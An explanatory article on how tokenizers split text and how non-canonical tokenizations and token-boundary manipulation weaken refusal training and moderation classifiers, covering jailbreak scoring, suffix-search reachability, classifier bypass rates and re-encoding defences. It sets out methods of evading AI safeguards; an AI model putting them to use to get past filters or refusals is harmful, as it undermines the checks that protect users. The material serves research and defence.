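# Non-canonical tokenization and token-boundary manipulation: how unusual splits of text weaken AI safety measures

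## How text becomes tokens, and where safety measures act

A large language model processes text in units called tokens, which range from a single byte to a whole word. Every model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits incoming text into tokens from this list and passes the number assigned to each one to the model.

A tokenizer's vocabulary usually allows several ways to split the same text into tokens, but the tokenizer outputs only one of them. Developers use text in this standard split to train chat models to refuse harmful requests and to train filters to catch such requests. When text arrives in an unusual split, the model often still interprets it correctly, but the refusal or the filter may fail.

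### From characters to numbers

OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022), a guide to the company's open-source tokenizer, uses the vocabulary of the GPT-4o models to split the sentence "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens, "t", "ikt", "oken", " is", " great" and "!". Two begin with a space because tokenizers of this kind usually attach a space to the word that follows it. The tokenizer then replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary, which gives 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212, 0.

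The model receives only those six numbers. The number 2488 doesn't show that the piece contains an o, a k, an e and an n, so the model has to learn any spelling during training. Its first layer looks up each number in a table to get a vector, a long list of values adjusted for that token during training. The later layers combine these vectors and compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds its number to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The tokenizer then turns the reply's numbers back into text.

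Pieces of words are a compromise between whole words and single characters. Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, a documentation page for a widely used library of models, explains that a vocabulary of whole words grows enormous and still cannot represent words left out of it. Single characters can represent any text, but they make sequences very long, and each carries little meaning. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, made up of 256 single bytes, 50,000 longer pieces and one marker for the end of a text.

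The vocabulary determines where a word is split. The oldest vocabulary in OpenAI's guide keeps the middle of "antidisestablishmentarianism" together as "establishment", a later one splits it into "establish" and "ment", and the one for GPT-4o splits it into "est" and "ablishment". That last split comes from counting letter sequences in a very large body of text, not from grammar.

### Three ways to cut a word

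*Objective vs. Search* (Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel, 2026) traces most current tokenizers to two algorithms, byte-pair encoding (BPE) and Unigram. An older algorithm, WordPiece, is still used in Google's text-analysis model BERT and its descendants. It matters here because developers often build classifiers on those models.

Byte-pair encoding began as a data compression method, and Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it to words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). Learning starts with single characters. The algorithm counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and records that merge as a rule. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches its planned size.

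To encode a new word, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the rules in the order in which it learned them. Sennrich and colleagues give a toy list of four rules, which come from the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". A dot marks the end of a word. The word "lower" is not among the four, and this is what the rules do to it:

| Rule | "lower" after the rule |
|---|---|
| (start) | l / o / w / e / r / · |
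| 1. r and · become r· | l / o / w / e / r· |
| 2. l and o become lo | lo / w / e / r· |
| 3. lo and w become low | low / e / r· |
| 4. e and r· become er· | low / er· |

The result is two tokens, a sensible split for a word that the learning phase never covered. The order of the rules matters, since rule 3 uses the "lo" from rule 2, and rule 4 uses the "r·" from rule 1. The result also depends on which symbols are adjacent. In "lowers", the s separates the r from the end mark, so rules 1 and 4 don't apply, and the word becomes five tokens: low / e / r / s / ·.

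Tempus, Whittington and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenisation via Convex Relaxations*, describe BPE as the algorithm behind virtually all modern language models. Current versions mostly start from the 256 byte values instead of from characters, which lets them encode any text. They also tend to split text at spaces before they merge anything. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Broken Tokens?* that a given word between spaces therefore always gets the same tokens, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

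WordPiece discards the merge rules and keeps only the vocabulary. It splits a word by taking the longest token that matches the start, then repeats this on the rest. Tokens that continue a word have a prefix, which is two hash signs in BERT. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "johanson", which becomes `johan` / `##son`. The result can differ from BPE's even with a tiny vocabulary, such as the one in Hugging Face's course chapter *WordPiece tokenization*, which includes `hu`, `hug`, `##s` and `##gs`. Longest match splits "hugs" into `hug` / `##s`. Applying the merges in order would give `hu` / `##gs`, because the rule that joins g and s comes first and leaves no separate g to join with `hu`.

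WordPiece fixes the first piece of a word before it processes the rest, so the opening letters strongly affect how the remainder is split. If no token matches at some point, the entire word becomes a single "unknown" token, even if its first half was ordinary.

Unigram, which Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, introduced, scores whole cuts against each other. Every token has a probability, roughly how common it is, and the probability of a cut is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

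P(cut) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(last token)

The tokenizer outputs the cut with the highest product. In the "hugs" example, suppose the made-up values are 0.02 for "hug", 0.05 for "s", and 0.01 each for "h" and "ug". The cut hug / s scores 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The cut h / ug / s scores 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000005, which is 200 times lower. Each extra piece multiplies the score by another number below one, so cuts into a few common pieces tend to score highest. A standard search method finds the highest-scoring cut without listing every candidate.

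Unigram also builds its vocabulary in the opposite direction from BPE. It starts with many more candidate tokens than it will keep and repeatedly removes the least useful ones, though it never removes single characters. T5 and XLNet, two older models associated with Google, use Unigram. The choice between these three algorithms matters a good deal for attacks on classifiers.

### Why many token sequences give one text

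Encoding turns text into tokens, and in normal use each of these tokenizers always produces the same token sequence for a given text. Decoding turns tokens back into text and is much simpler, since it only involves looking up the piece of text for each token's number and joining the pieces together.

Decoding joins tokens into text and discards the boundaries between them. Tempus and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of five tokens, "d", "o", "g", "do" and "og". The sequences do / g, d / og and d / o / g all decode to "dog". Encoding a text and then decoding the result returns the original text, but decoding a token sequence and then encoding the result may not return the original sequence. For example, if the tokenizer encodes "dog" as do / g, then decoding and re-encoding d / og produces do / g.

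Real vocabularies allow many token sequences for the same string, because BPE keeps the intermediate pieces it made while building longer tokens, like "lo" and "r·" in the table above, along with all the single characters or bytes. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) counts 78 token sequences for the string "Hello, world".

These sequences look identical on a screen but are different inputs to the model. In Kudo's example vocabulary, "Hello World" becomes 13586, 137, 255 if the first word is split after "Hell", and 320, 7363, 255 if it is split after "H". The first two numbers differ, and the model can relate the two versions only through what it has learned about its tokens.

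### Refusal training and moderation classifiers

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. The tokenizer first splits that text into tokens in the standard way. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that the model therefore never sees any other split in its training data, although it still assigns the others some probability. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and does not reliably refuse anything.

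Developers add refusal afterwards, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue the training on example conversations, each pairing a request with the reply a good assistant would give. If the request is harmful, that reply is a refusal. By convention, as Zheng and colleagues explain, only the reply's tokens count towards the training error, so the model learns to produce the refusal when the request comes before it, but not to produce the request itself. In preference training, human raters or other models mark which of two replies to the same request is better, and training makes that reply more probable relative to the other. For a harmful request, they should mark a refusal as better. Both stages train the model to make a refusal the likely continuation of some token sequences, rather than giving it a list of forbidden requests that software could check. The tokenizer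 split all the examples used in this training in the ordinary way.

A moderation classifier is a separate model, often much smaller than the chat model, that labels text as safe or unsafe. A developer can put it before the chat model to check requests, after it to check replies, or both. It outputs a score, and the surrounding software blocks the message if the score passes a threshold. *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) lists toxic messages, spam and prompt injection (text that tries to hijack a model's instructions) among the threats these classifiers guard against. A classifier normally has its own tokenizer and vocabulary, so the two tokenizers may well split the same request in different places, and the classifier judges a different sequence of numbers from the one the chat model receives. Like the chat model's training, though, the classifier's training leaves out unusual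 splits, because developers use labelled text that its tokenizer has cut in the standard way.

### Measuring a failure

Many researchers have measured weakened refusals by searching replies for typical refusal phrases and counting a success whenever they found none. However, a reply without a refusal can still be useless to anyone who wants to do harm.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a score to deal with this. An evaluator model gets the harmful request and the reply. It decides whether the reply is a refusal, and it rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5. After converting both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, the method computes

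score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal always scores 0, and so does a compliant reply with the lowest rating on both counts. A reply with a 4 for specificity and a 3 for convincingness gets (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.625. Papers usually report the average over many requests, which hides something: an average of 0.3 can mean that a few replies were fully harmful or that most were slightly so. The benchmark has 313 requests, enough by its makers' calculation to pin an average down to within about 0.05 in the worst case, with 90% confidence. A gap of a few hundredths between two attacks may well be noise.

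Souly and colleagues compared the StrongREJECT score with human ratings. Five raters judged 1,361 replies to requests altered by 17 jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to answer what it would normally refuse). On a scale from 0 to 1, matching refusal phrases overstated the harm by 0.484 on average, while the version of StrongREJECT that follows written scoring instructions overstated it by 0.012. When the jailbreaks were ranked by effectiveness, phrase matching had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with +0.85 for StrongREJECT.

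Part of the explanation is that jailbreaks tend to make answers worse. The same team tried them on Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusal in other models tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin. GPT-4o also tended to do worse on harmless exam questions when the more successful jailbreaks were applied to them. An unusual tokenization could easily make refusal less likely and the answer worse, and counting non-refusals would measure only the first effect.

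The two scoring methods can give very different results. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, for which models have little training data. The attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when judged by refusal phrases, but in only 4 (2.7%) when a model applied the StrongREJECT criteria. That model was not the original StrongREJECT evaluator, so the earlier comparison with human raters doesn't establish that its scores are reliable. However, the researchers also read 50 of the replies themselves and found that in 31 the model had only translated the request back into English.

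The number of attempts also affects the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, 50 undisguised harmful requests 100 times each. The success rate was 100% when judged by refusal phrases and still 50% by the StrongREJECT criteria. An attack scored on the best of many tries will look strong even if each try is weak, so its success rate means little without the number of tries.

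For moderation classifiers, the corresponding measure is the bypass rate, the share of harmful inputs that the classifier labels safe. The chat model may still refuse an input that gets past the classifier. The bypass rate also includes inputs that the classifier would miss without any manipulation. Schulz and colleagues instead report an attack success rate, the share of initially caught inputs that the classifier missed after manipulation. The two rates can differ widely. One prompt-injection detector they tested caught only 35.6% of 1,000 samples in the original wording, and it still caught all of those after manipulation. The attack success rate was therefore 0%, while the bypass rate was 64.4%. The samples came from a game in which players try to trick a chatbot, so some were probably harmless, which would make the true bypass rate somewhat lower.

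## Two ways to change the tokens a model sees

Someone can give a model an unusual token sequence either by spelling the same text with tokens the tokenizer would not have chosen, or by changing the text slightly so that the tokenizer splits it differently. The model receives similar input either way, but the two methods require different access and call for different defences.

### Canonical and non-canonical tokenizations

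Take a text x, which is a string of characters, and a vocabulary V. A tokenization of x is a sequence of tokens from V that gives x when joined end to end:

v₁ ∘ v₂ ∘ … ∘ vₘ = x

The small circle means "joined to". In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) write T(x) for the set of all such sequences, given the vocabulary. The sequence that the tokenizer outputs is the canonical tokenization of x, and every other sequence in the set is non-canonical.

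*Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin", which Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer splits into p / enguin. The vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", so peng / uin is a valid but non-canonical tokenization of the same word. Steger and colleagues use a made-up vocabulary that contains "revolution", the pieces "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", and every single letter. The canonical tokenization is the single token "revolution", while re / v / ol / ution and the ten separate letters are both non-canonical.

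The canonical sequence is the one the tokenizer outputs, which isn't necessarily a correct or sensible division of the text. For example, p / enguin is hardly better than peng / uin. The model also doesn't always assign the canonical sequence the highest probability. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the tokenizer of Google's Gemma splits "tongueless" so that it ends in uel / ess. Gemma gave this split about 47% of the word's total probability and tongue / less about 52%. Such cases are exceptions, though. In the short texts that the team could search completely, the canonical sequence was always the most probable.

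The formal definition has a gap because it treats tokens as pieces of text, while the model receives numbers. Different numbers can decode to the same text, as 330 and 235317 both decode to "q" in Gemma 2. Geh and colleagues (2025) counted 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3. (The second figure can exceed the size of the vocabulary because 100 entries with the same text make 4,950 pairs.) Swapping one "q" for the other gives the model a different input without changing the text or where it is split. Strictly speaking, then, the term "canonical" applies to the sequence of numbers.

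### Why there are so many

A text of n characters has n − 1 gaps between neighbouring characters, and each gap either has a cut or doesn't. That gives 2 × 2 × … × 2, with n − 1 twos, so at most 2^(n−1) splits. One of the examples that Zheng and colleagues use is `_cat`, where the underscore stands for the space before the word. It has four characters and three gaps, hence eight splits:

| Number of tokens | Splits of `_cat` |
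|---|---|
| 1 | `_cat` |
| 2 | `_` / `cat`, `_c` / `at`, `_ca` / `t` |
| 3 | `_` / `c` / `at`, `_` / `ca` / `t`, `_c` / `a` / `t` |
| 4 | `_` / `c` / `a` / `t` |

This is an upper limit, because every piece has to be in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has no token for `_ca`, seven splits remain, and if it also has none for `ca`, six remain. With a vocabulary built from bytes, n should count bytes instead of characters. An English letter takes one byte, but an accented letter or a Chinese character takes several, and a tokenization can split the character between those bytes.

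Real vocabularies can come fairly close to the ceiling. Geh, Zhang and colleagues report that "Tokens" has 52 tokenizations under Llama 2's tokenizer. Six letters allow at most 32, so the count presumably includes the space mark that this tokenizer puts before a word, which raises the ceiling to 64.

The number of possible splits multiplies with each added word. If each word in a ten-word sentence has eight splits, the sentence has 8¹⁰, or slightly more than a billion. The same team calculated that the abstract of its own paper has more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenizations under Llama 2's vocabulary.

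Counting them is still easy. The team draws each position in the text as a point and each usable token as an arrow from its start to its end. A tokenization is then a path from the first point to the last. To find the number of ways to reach a point, you add up the counts for all the points with arrows leading to it. For `_cat`, with all pieces available, this gives 1 for the starting point and then 1, 2, 4 and 8. A program can count the paths for a long text this way without listing any of them. Finding the path that a language model gives the highest probability is much harder, because each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it. The paper proves that this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast on long texts.

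The number of ways to split text was already a problem for filters before chat models existed. *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), a study of hate-speech detectors, considered evasion by inserting spaces into words. A single space can go in n − 1 places in a word of n characters, and the combinations across a sentence quickly become too many for a developer to include them all in the training data.

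### Tokenization distance

A tokenization can differ from the canonical one in a single word or throughout the text. Geh and colleagues (2025) measure the difference with a form of edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into another. In their version, each inserted token adds 1 to the distance and deleted tokens add nothing.

Llama 3's tokenizer splits "tokenization" into token / ization. Changing this to token / iza / tion means deleting "ization", which adds nothing to the distance, and inserting "iza" and "tion", which add 1 each, so the distance is 2. The distance from p / enguin to peng / uin is also 2. Splitting "tokenization" into its twelve letters gives a distance of 12, the maximum for a word of that length.

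The measure isn't symmetric. Going from token / iza / tion to token / ization takes one insertion, so the distance in that direction is 1. Papers therefore have to state the starting point, which is normally the canonical tokenization. The measure leaves out deletions for a practical reason. Geh and colleagues know of no fast way to draw tokenizations at random at a chosen distance if deletions are also counted, and they suspect that none exists. Their appendix also gives a shortcut that compares only the positions of the cuts. For token / ization and token / iza / tion it gives 0 or 1, depending on the direction, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the insertion count.

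The number of tokenizations is greatest at distances of about half the length of the text. For example, a twelve-letter word has at most 2,048 splits, of which only 11 consist of two tokens, while 924 consist of six or seven. If software picks among all tokenizations with equal probability, the result will almost certainly be heavily fragmented. Experiments on such "random" tokenizations therefore test distant ones, and their results may not hold for a text in which only one or two words are split differently.

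Raw distances also grow with the length of the text, so researchers rescale them, though not in the same way. Take token / iza / tion again:

- Geh and colleagues (2025) divide the distance by the largest possible one, which gives 2/12, or about 0.17.
- Steger and colleagues divide the number of splits by the number of canonical tokens, which gives 1/2.
- Zheng and colleagues divide the new number of tokens by the canonical number, which gives 3/2.

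On Geh and colleagues' scale, a value of 1 is the greatest possible departure from the canonical tokenization. On Steger and colleagues' scale, it means an average of one split per canonical token, and on Zheng and colleagues' scale, it means a sequence no longer than the canonical one. Curves from the three papers therefore can't simply be plotted on the same axis.

### Same text or changed text

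Resegmentation keeps the text x but replaces its canonical tokenization with another member of T(x). Boundary manipulation changes x slightly to produce x′, and the model receives the canonical tokenization of x′, whose tokens are unusual for the original word.

When "lower" became "lowers" under the toy merge rules, for example, the added s also broke up the unaltered "er" before it. People can cause this on purpose or by accident. In *TokSuite*, a set of models and tests for comparing tokenizers, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) describe a spacing error in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count"). Llama 3.2's tokenizer then produces gü / ns / ay / ısı, where "ns" combines the last letter of one word with the first letter of the next.

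Decoding the tokens into text and tokenizing that text again distinguishes resegmentation from boundary manipulation. After resegmentation, the token IDs change because the tokenizer produces the canonical sequence. After boundary manipulation, they stay the same because the sequence was already canonical for the altered text.

The literature doesn't use consistent names for these methods. Geh and colleagues (2025) call their attack "retokenization" in a figure caption, and later recommend that developers "retokenize" all inputs as a defence. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses "local retokenization" for a repair to faulty vocabulary entries. The attack and the repair are both forms of resegmentation, while the defence is re-encoding, which undoes resegmentation. For boundary manipulation, *Emoji Attack* (2024) uses "token segmentation bias" to mean the errors a safety classifier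 makes when an inserted character splits a word into different tokens.

### Hard cases

Adding a space inside a word, as in "pen guin", is clearly a boundary manipulation, but adding one at the very end of the input is a less clear case. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) appended a space to the fixed template that surrounds a user's request, after the label that opens the assistant's reply. This isn't resegmentation, because the text is one character longer, but it doesn't change the tokens of any earlier word either. The only difference is that the space becomes its own token, when it would normally have joined the first word of the reply.

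A lone-space token is rare in ordinary text and occurs in unusual places. Lin and colleagues tokenized 10,000 samples of web text and found that, with Llama 3's tokenizer, a number followed the lone space in 96% of cases. The appended space is best counted as a boundary manipulation where the prompt meets the reply.

Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, includes **invisible characters**, which take up no space on a screen. Inserting one leaves the text looking the same but changes the string, so this is not resegmentation. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) examined ten tokenizers and found that they consistently preserve such characters. About 22% of the invisible characters added exactly one token, close to the 21% for emojis.

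Accented letters can also look identical but be encoded differently. The letter é can be a single code, or an e followed by a separate code for the accent. *Data interference* (2025) explains that Unicode calls these two forms "canonically" equivalent, a term unrelated to canonical tokenization. Most tokenizers treat them as different texts, but some convert variants into a standard form before splitting the text. The tokenizer for XGLM, a multilingual model, does this, and Altıntaş and colleagues found that it made their XGLM-style model far more resistant to styled characters than the others. If the conversion removes the alteration, the tokens are the same as for the plain text and the manipulation has no effect. However, decoding no longer returns what the user typed, so for these tokenizers x in the definition has to be the text after conversion.

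An ordinary typo changes the text and often breaks a familiar word into fragments, just as a deliberate boundary manipulation does. The only difference is the writer's intention, which isn't visible in the tokens. Some typos don't cause fragmentation. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokenizer may well have a single token for "teh" if its training text contained it often enough. Zheng and colleagues found evidence that models also treat correctly spelled text as if it contained misspellings when it is split in unusual places.

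A rare name can be split into several tokens without any manipulation. A tokenizer may represent "Emily" as one token and "Emilee" as two (Emi / lee), and both tokenizations are canonical. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register against 12 tokenizers. They found that 23,095 names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, including 4,052 that were a single token in all 12. The other 95% or so were split in every tokenizer.

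Fragmentation is therefore poor evidence of an attack. A filter that flagged fragmented words would flag most names, and it would flag some groups' names more often than others'. Among the more common names, 64.8% of those associated with white men were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 12.1% of those associated with Black women. Emi / ly, by contrast, would be a resegmentation wherever the tokenizer has "Emily" as one token, although it has no more pieces than Emi / lee. A sequence is canonical if it matches the tokenizer's output for that exact text, regardless of how many pieces it has.

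**A model's own reply.** Models sometimes produce a non-canonical sequence without an attacker. Geh, Zhang and colleagues let models generate text freely and found that the share of fully canonical outputs fell as the outputs grew longer. Most of the non-canonical ones were code or text in languages other than English. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) proves that, with BPE, Unigram and WordPiece tokenizers, a non-canonical sequence stays non-canonical whatever tokens follow. This likely explains the effect of length, since a single non-canonical split makes the whole reply non-canonical and a longer reply has more chances to contain one.

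### Related attacks and faults

An adversarial suffix is a string, often gibberish, that an attacker finds by automated search and adds to the end of a request. Its effect comes from the added tokens, whereas resegmentation adds no text and boundary manipulation works by changing how nearby words split.

Replacing letters with look-alikes, such as a Latin a with a Cyrillic а, changes how a word splits, so it overlaps with boundary manipulation. But it also changes the characters themselves, and may produce rare or unknown tokens instead of familiar smaller pieces. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), replacing 20% of the characters with look-alikes cut a detector's success at recognising machine-written text from 100% to 59%.

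Glitch tokens are vocabulary entries that a model handles wrongly, often because they were rare in its training text. They cause errors even in canonically tokenized text, so the problem is the token rather than how the text was split. In an example from Tang and colleagues, "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, led a model to describe a game about building forts. Their repair makes models more reliable by resegmenting the text to replace the faulty token with smaller ones that spell the same thing. It fixed 85.1% of glitch tokens on average across ten models.

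Chat formats also reserve control tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. *MetaBreak* (2025) studies attacks that insert these tokens to falsify the structure of the conversation. The words of the request can keep their usual tokens.

The partial-token problem arises in normal use, when a prompt ends partway through what would have been a single token. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, gave a small Llama 3.2 model the prompt "natural language processin". The model assigned a probability of 0.002 to the missing "g". During training, "processing" had always been a single token, so the separate tokens process / in were a sign that a different letter would follow. The prompt is canonical by itself, but adding "g" as a new token makes the sequence non-canonical. The model gave the canonical tokenization of the finished phrase about 30 million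 times the probability of the non-canonical one.

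## Which token sequences a user can send

If someone types "penguin" into a chat box, Llama 3's tokenizer splits it into p / enguin, and the model receives those two tokens. The user can't make the model receive peng / uin instead, because that sequence spells only "penguin", which the tokenizer always splits as p / enguin.

A token sequence is reachable if the tokenizer outputs it for at least one text. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* defines the set of such sequences as

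D = { τ(σ) : σ ∈ Σ* }

where Σ* contains every possible text σ and τ is the tokenizer. The test that tells resegmentation from boundary manipulation, decoding a sequence and tokenizing the result, is also the test for reachability. A resegmented prompt is therefore never reachable, while one altered by boundary manipulation always is.

Putting a word in a longer message doesn't help a user get a non-canonical split of it. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* proves that every stretch of a canonical sequence is also canonical under BPE, Unigram and WordPiece. If the tokenizer split "penguin" into peng / uin within a long message, it would also split the word that way on its own. Special rules for spaces and English contractions may allow a few exceptions. Boundary manipulation doesn't have this limit, because a user can type an altered word such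 as "lowers" into any text box.

Users also cannot send some single tokens as text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, ran the decode-and-tokenize test on individual vocabulary entries and found some that no text produces, usually because of configuration errors or conflicts between learned tokens and those developers added by hand. The tokenizer of an early OLMo model had more than 200 such tokens, all combinations of spaces and line breaks.

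A sequence must be reachable for a chat user to send it, but that isn't enough, because the user controls only part of the text. For example, Lin and colleagues added a trailing space after the assistant's label. The resulting sequence is canonical, but the space is in the template, where a chat user can't type.

### Who can send what

People who download a model's weights run the tokenizer themselves, or skip it, and can give the model any list of numbers they like.

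Some servers also accept token numbers. One is vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. According to its documentation, the "prompt" field of a completion request can hold a text, a list of texts, a list of token numbers or a list of such lists. A client can also send vectors in place of tokens, which bypasses the vocabulary. Outsiders' access to these options depends on whether the operator exposes the server directly or puts an ordinary chat page in front of it.

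Most people use hosted models through text alone. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for jailbreak research, describes the usual chat interface, in which the user supplies messages for each role and the server joins them into one text and tokenizes it out of the user's view. Geh and colleagues acknowledge that resegmentation cannot work on such a service. Their search also needs the model's output probabilities, which many companies restrict. An attacker could run the search on an open model instead, but would still have no way to submit the resulting token sequence to the hosted one.

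| Access | Resegmentation | Boundary manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Possible | Possible |
| Service that accepts token numbers | Possible unless the server re-encodes | Possible |
| Text-only service | Impossible | Possible |

Someone who hides instructions in a web page for an AI assistant to read belongs in the bottom row, because the assistant's software tokenizes the page as text. Geh and colleagues tested prompt injection with resegmented text, but their attacker intercepts a harmless request and appends chosen tokens to it. This requires access between the tokenizer and the model, and an attacker with that access can probably do worse things.

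### When a search leaves the set of real texts

The mismatch between tokens and text also affects attacks that don't involve resegmentation. Many automated searches for adversarial suffixes work directly on token IDs, swapping one for another and keeping the swaps that make the model more likely to comply. This procedure doesn't guarantee that any text tokenizes to the final sequence.

Researchers knew this and filtered their candidates, but according to *AdversariaLLM*, earlier toolboxes checked the suffix by itself. They decoded it, tokenized it again and kept it if the tokens matched. This check misses merges where the suffix meets the request or the template. For example, under the earlier toy merge rules, a request might end in "lo" and the suffix begin with "w". The tokenizer outputs lo and w when it processes the two pieces separately, so both pass. But it merges them into the single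 token "low" when it processes the joined text, so a model behind a text-only service would never receive lo / w.

Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025) prove in *UTF-8 Plumbing* that tokenizing pieces of text separately always leaves a token boundary where they join, whereas tokenizing the whole text can produce a token that spans the join. *AdversariaLLM* therefore tokenizes the entire conversation, including the template, and tests the resulting token sequence.

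In the toolbox's own evaluation, which used 750,000 candidates from 3,000 runs of GCG, a standard suffix search, the older check rejected 54.7% of candidates and the toolbox's check rejected 56.4%. The 1.7-point difference is nearly 13,000 candidates, or slightly under 4% of those the older check had passed, and it affected 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed were unreachable. The 54.7% may be more striking, since a search with no filter would spend over half its effort on sequences no text-only user could send.

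These are intermediate candidates, not finished attacks, so the figures don't show how many published successes were unreachable. Correct reachability checks don't necessarily lower success rates. Combined with other repairs, such as fixes for misaligned spaces and wrong end-of-turn tokens, they raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models. The toolbox's reported results don't separate the effect of the reachability check from that of the other repairs.

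A published score from a search over tokens can therefore overstate or understate the risk to a hosted service, though it is sound for people who run the model themselves. For everyone else, it matters whether the researchers turned the final prompt into text, tokenized the whole conversation and scored the model's reply to the result. A correct filter would reject every resegmentation candidate, so resegmentation results on open models apply only to people who can send token IDs.

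### Re-encoding as a defence

A server that accepts token numbers can decode every prompt to text and tokenize it again. Geh and colleagues call this the obvious defence, but say it fully solves the problem only if the tokenizer is bijective, meaning that token sequences and texts correspond one to one. They argue that most deployed tokenizers are not bijective, citing pairs of tokens that decode to the same string. They count 121,995 such pairs in OLMo 2, in addition to those in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.

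Re-encoding works even when the vocabulary contains duplicate tokens, so this objection to the defence fails. Suppose an attacker replaces one of Gemma 2's two tokens for "q" with the other. Both decode to "q", and the tokenizer then outputs whichever of the two it always uses. The result depends only on the text, so it is canonical. Strict bijectivity would also rule out every practical vocabulary, since they can all spell "dog" as both do / g and d / og. Re-encoding works because decoding is many-to-one and discards the attacker's choice of split.

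Bijectivity does matter for whether re-encoding loses anything that an honest user wanted to keep. The main candidate for such a loss is incomplete characters, which arise when a tokenizer divides a character's bytes between tokens. In an example from Firestone and colleagues, one vocabulary splits the three bytes of the first letter of the *Rigveda* into a two-byte token and a one-byte token, neither of which is a character by itself. Software that decodes either token alone outputs a replacement symbol, usually a question mark in a diamond. It outputs the same symbol for any other fragment, so tokens with different contents look like duplicates. Land and Bartolo left such tokens out of their reachability test because tokens of this kind can't be decoded to a string.

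These fragments may account for nearly all the conflicting pairs, since k tokens that decode to the same symbol form k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Gemma's vocabulary has a token for each of the 256 byte values. According to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026), 128 of these values stand for ordinary ASCII characters (unaccented letters, digits, punctuation and control codes), 115 occur only as parts of longer characters, and 13 never occur in valid text. The last two groups give 128 byte tokens that don't decode to a character on their own, which would form 128 × 127 / 2 = 8,128 of Gemma 2's 8,381 pairs. The other 253 pairs could include real duplicates like "q". Land and Bartolo found that the Gemma tokenizers have byte tokens for many ASCII characters that already have their own token, and that these duplicate byte tokens are unreachable.

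The larger counts fit the same explanation. A group of 787 look-alike tokens, just 0.6% of the vocabulary, would produce 309,291 of Llama 3's 309,862 pairs. For OLMo 2, 494 tokens would produce 121,771 pairs. Groups of this size are plausible because a tokenizer that merges bytes step by step keeps the incomplete characters it forms along the way as tokens. This is an inference from the totals, which a list of the pairs could confirm or refute.

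If the inference is right, most of the conflicts arise only when software decodes tokens one at a time. A server that decodes the whole prompt at once joins the two parts of the Sanskrit letter, and it loses information only when some bytes don't form a complete character, as when a reply stops halfway through an emoji. It also has to carry control tokens over separately, since tokenizing their written form may not restore them.

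Re-encoding therefore stops resegmentation wherever the operator controls the input. It does not stop boundary manipulation, which needs a different defence, such as translating tokens from another tokenizer. People who run an open model themselves can also remove the re-encoding step.

Some users need their exact tokens. Geh and colleagues mention fine-tuning and embedding jobs. Exact tokens also matter in reinforcement learning for AI agents, where developers reward a model for good results and adjust it on the tokens it generated. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of a model that writes "HAVING" as H / AVING. If the training software stores the text and tokenizes it again, it gets HAV / ING and adjusts the model on a sequence the model never produced, which can make training unstable. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* advises developers to "never re-encode tokens you've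 decoded". Since version 0.10.2, vLLM has been able to return token numbers with its replies so that developers can train on the original tokens.

Developers of training software thus have good reason to avoid re-encoding, even though it protects against resegmentation. This conflict looks manageable because the tokens used in training come from the developer's own model, so a company could re-encode only what outsiders send.

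### Non-canonical tokens in a model's own output

Re-encoding prompts leaves one source of unusual splits, the model's own output. Each token the model generates goes straight back into its input without passing through the tokenizer. If the model splits a word unusually, that split stays in its input for the rest of the reply, even on text-only services.

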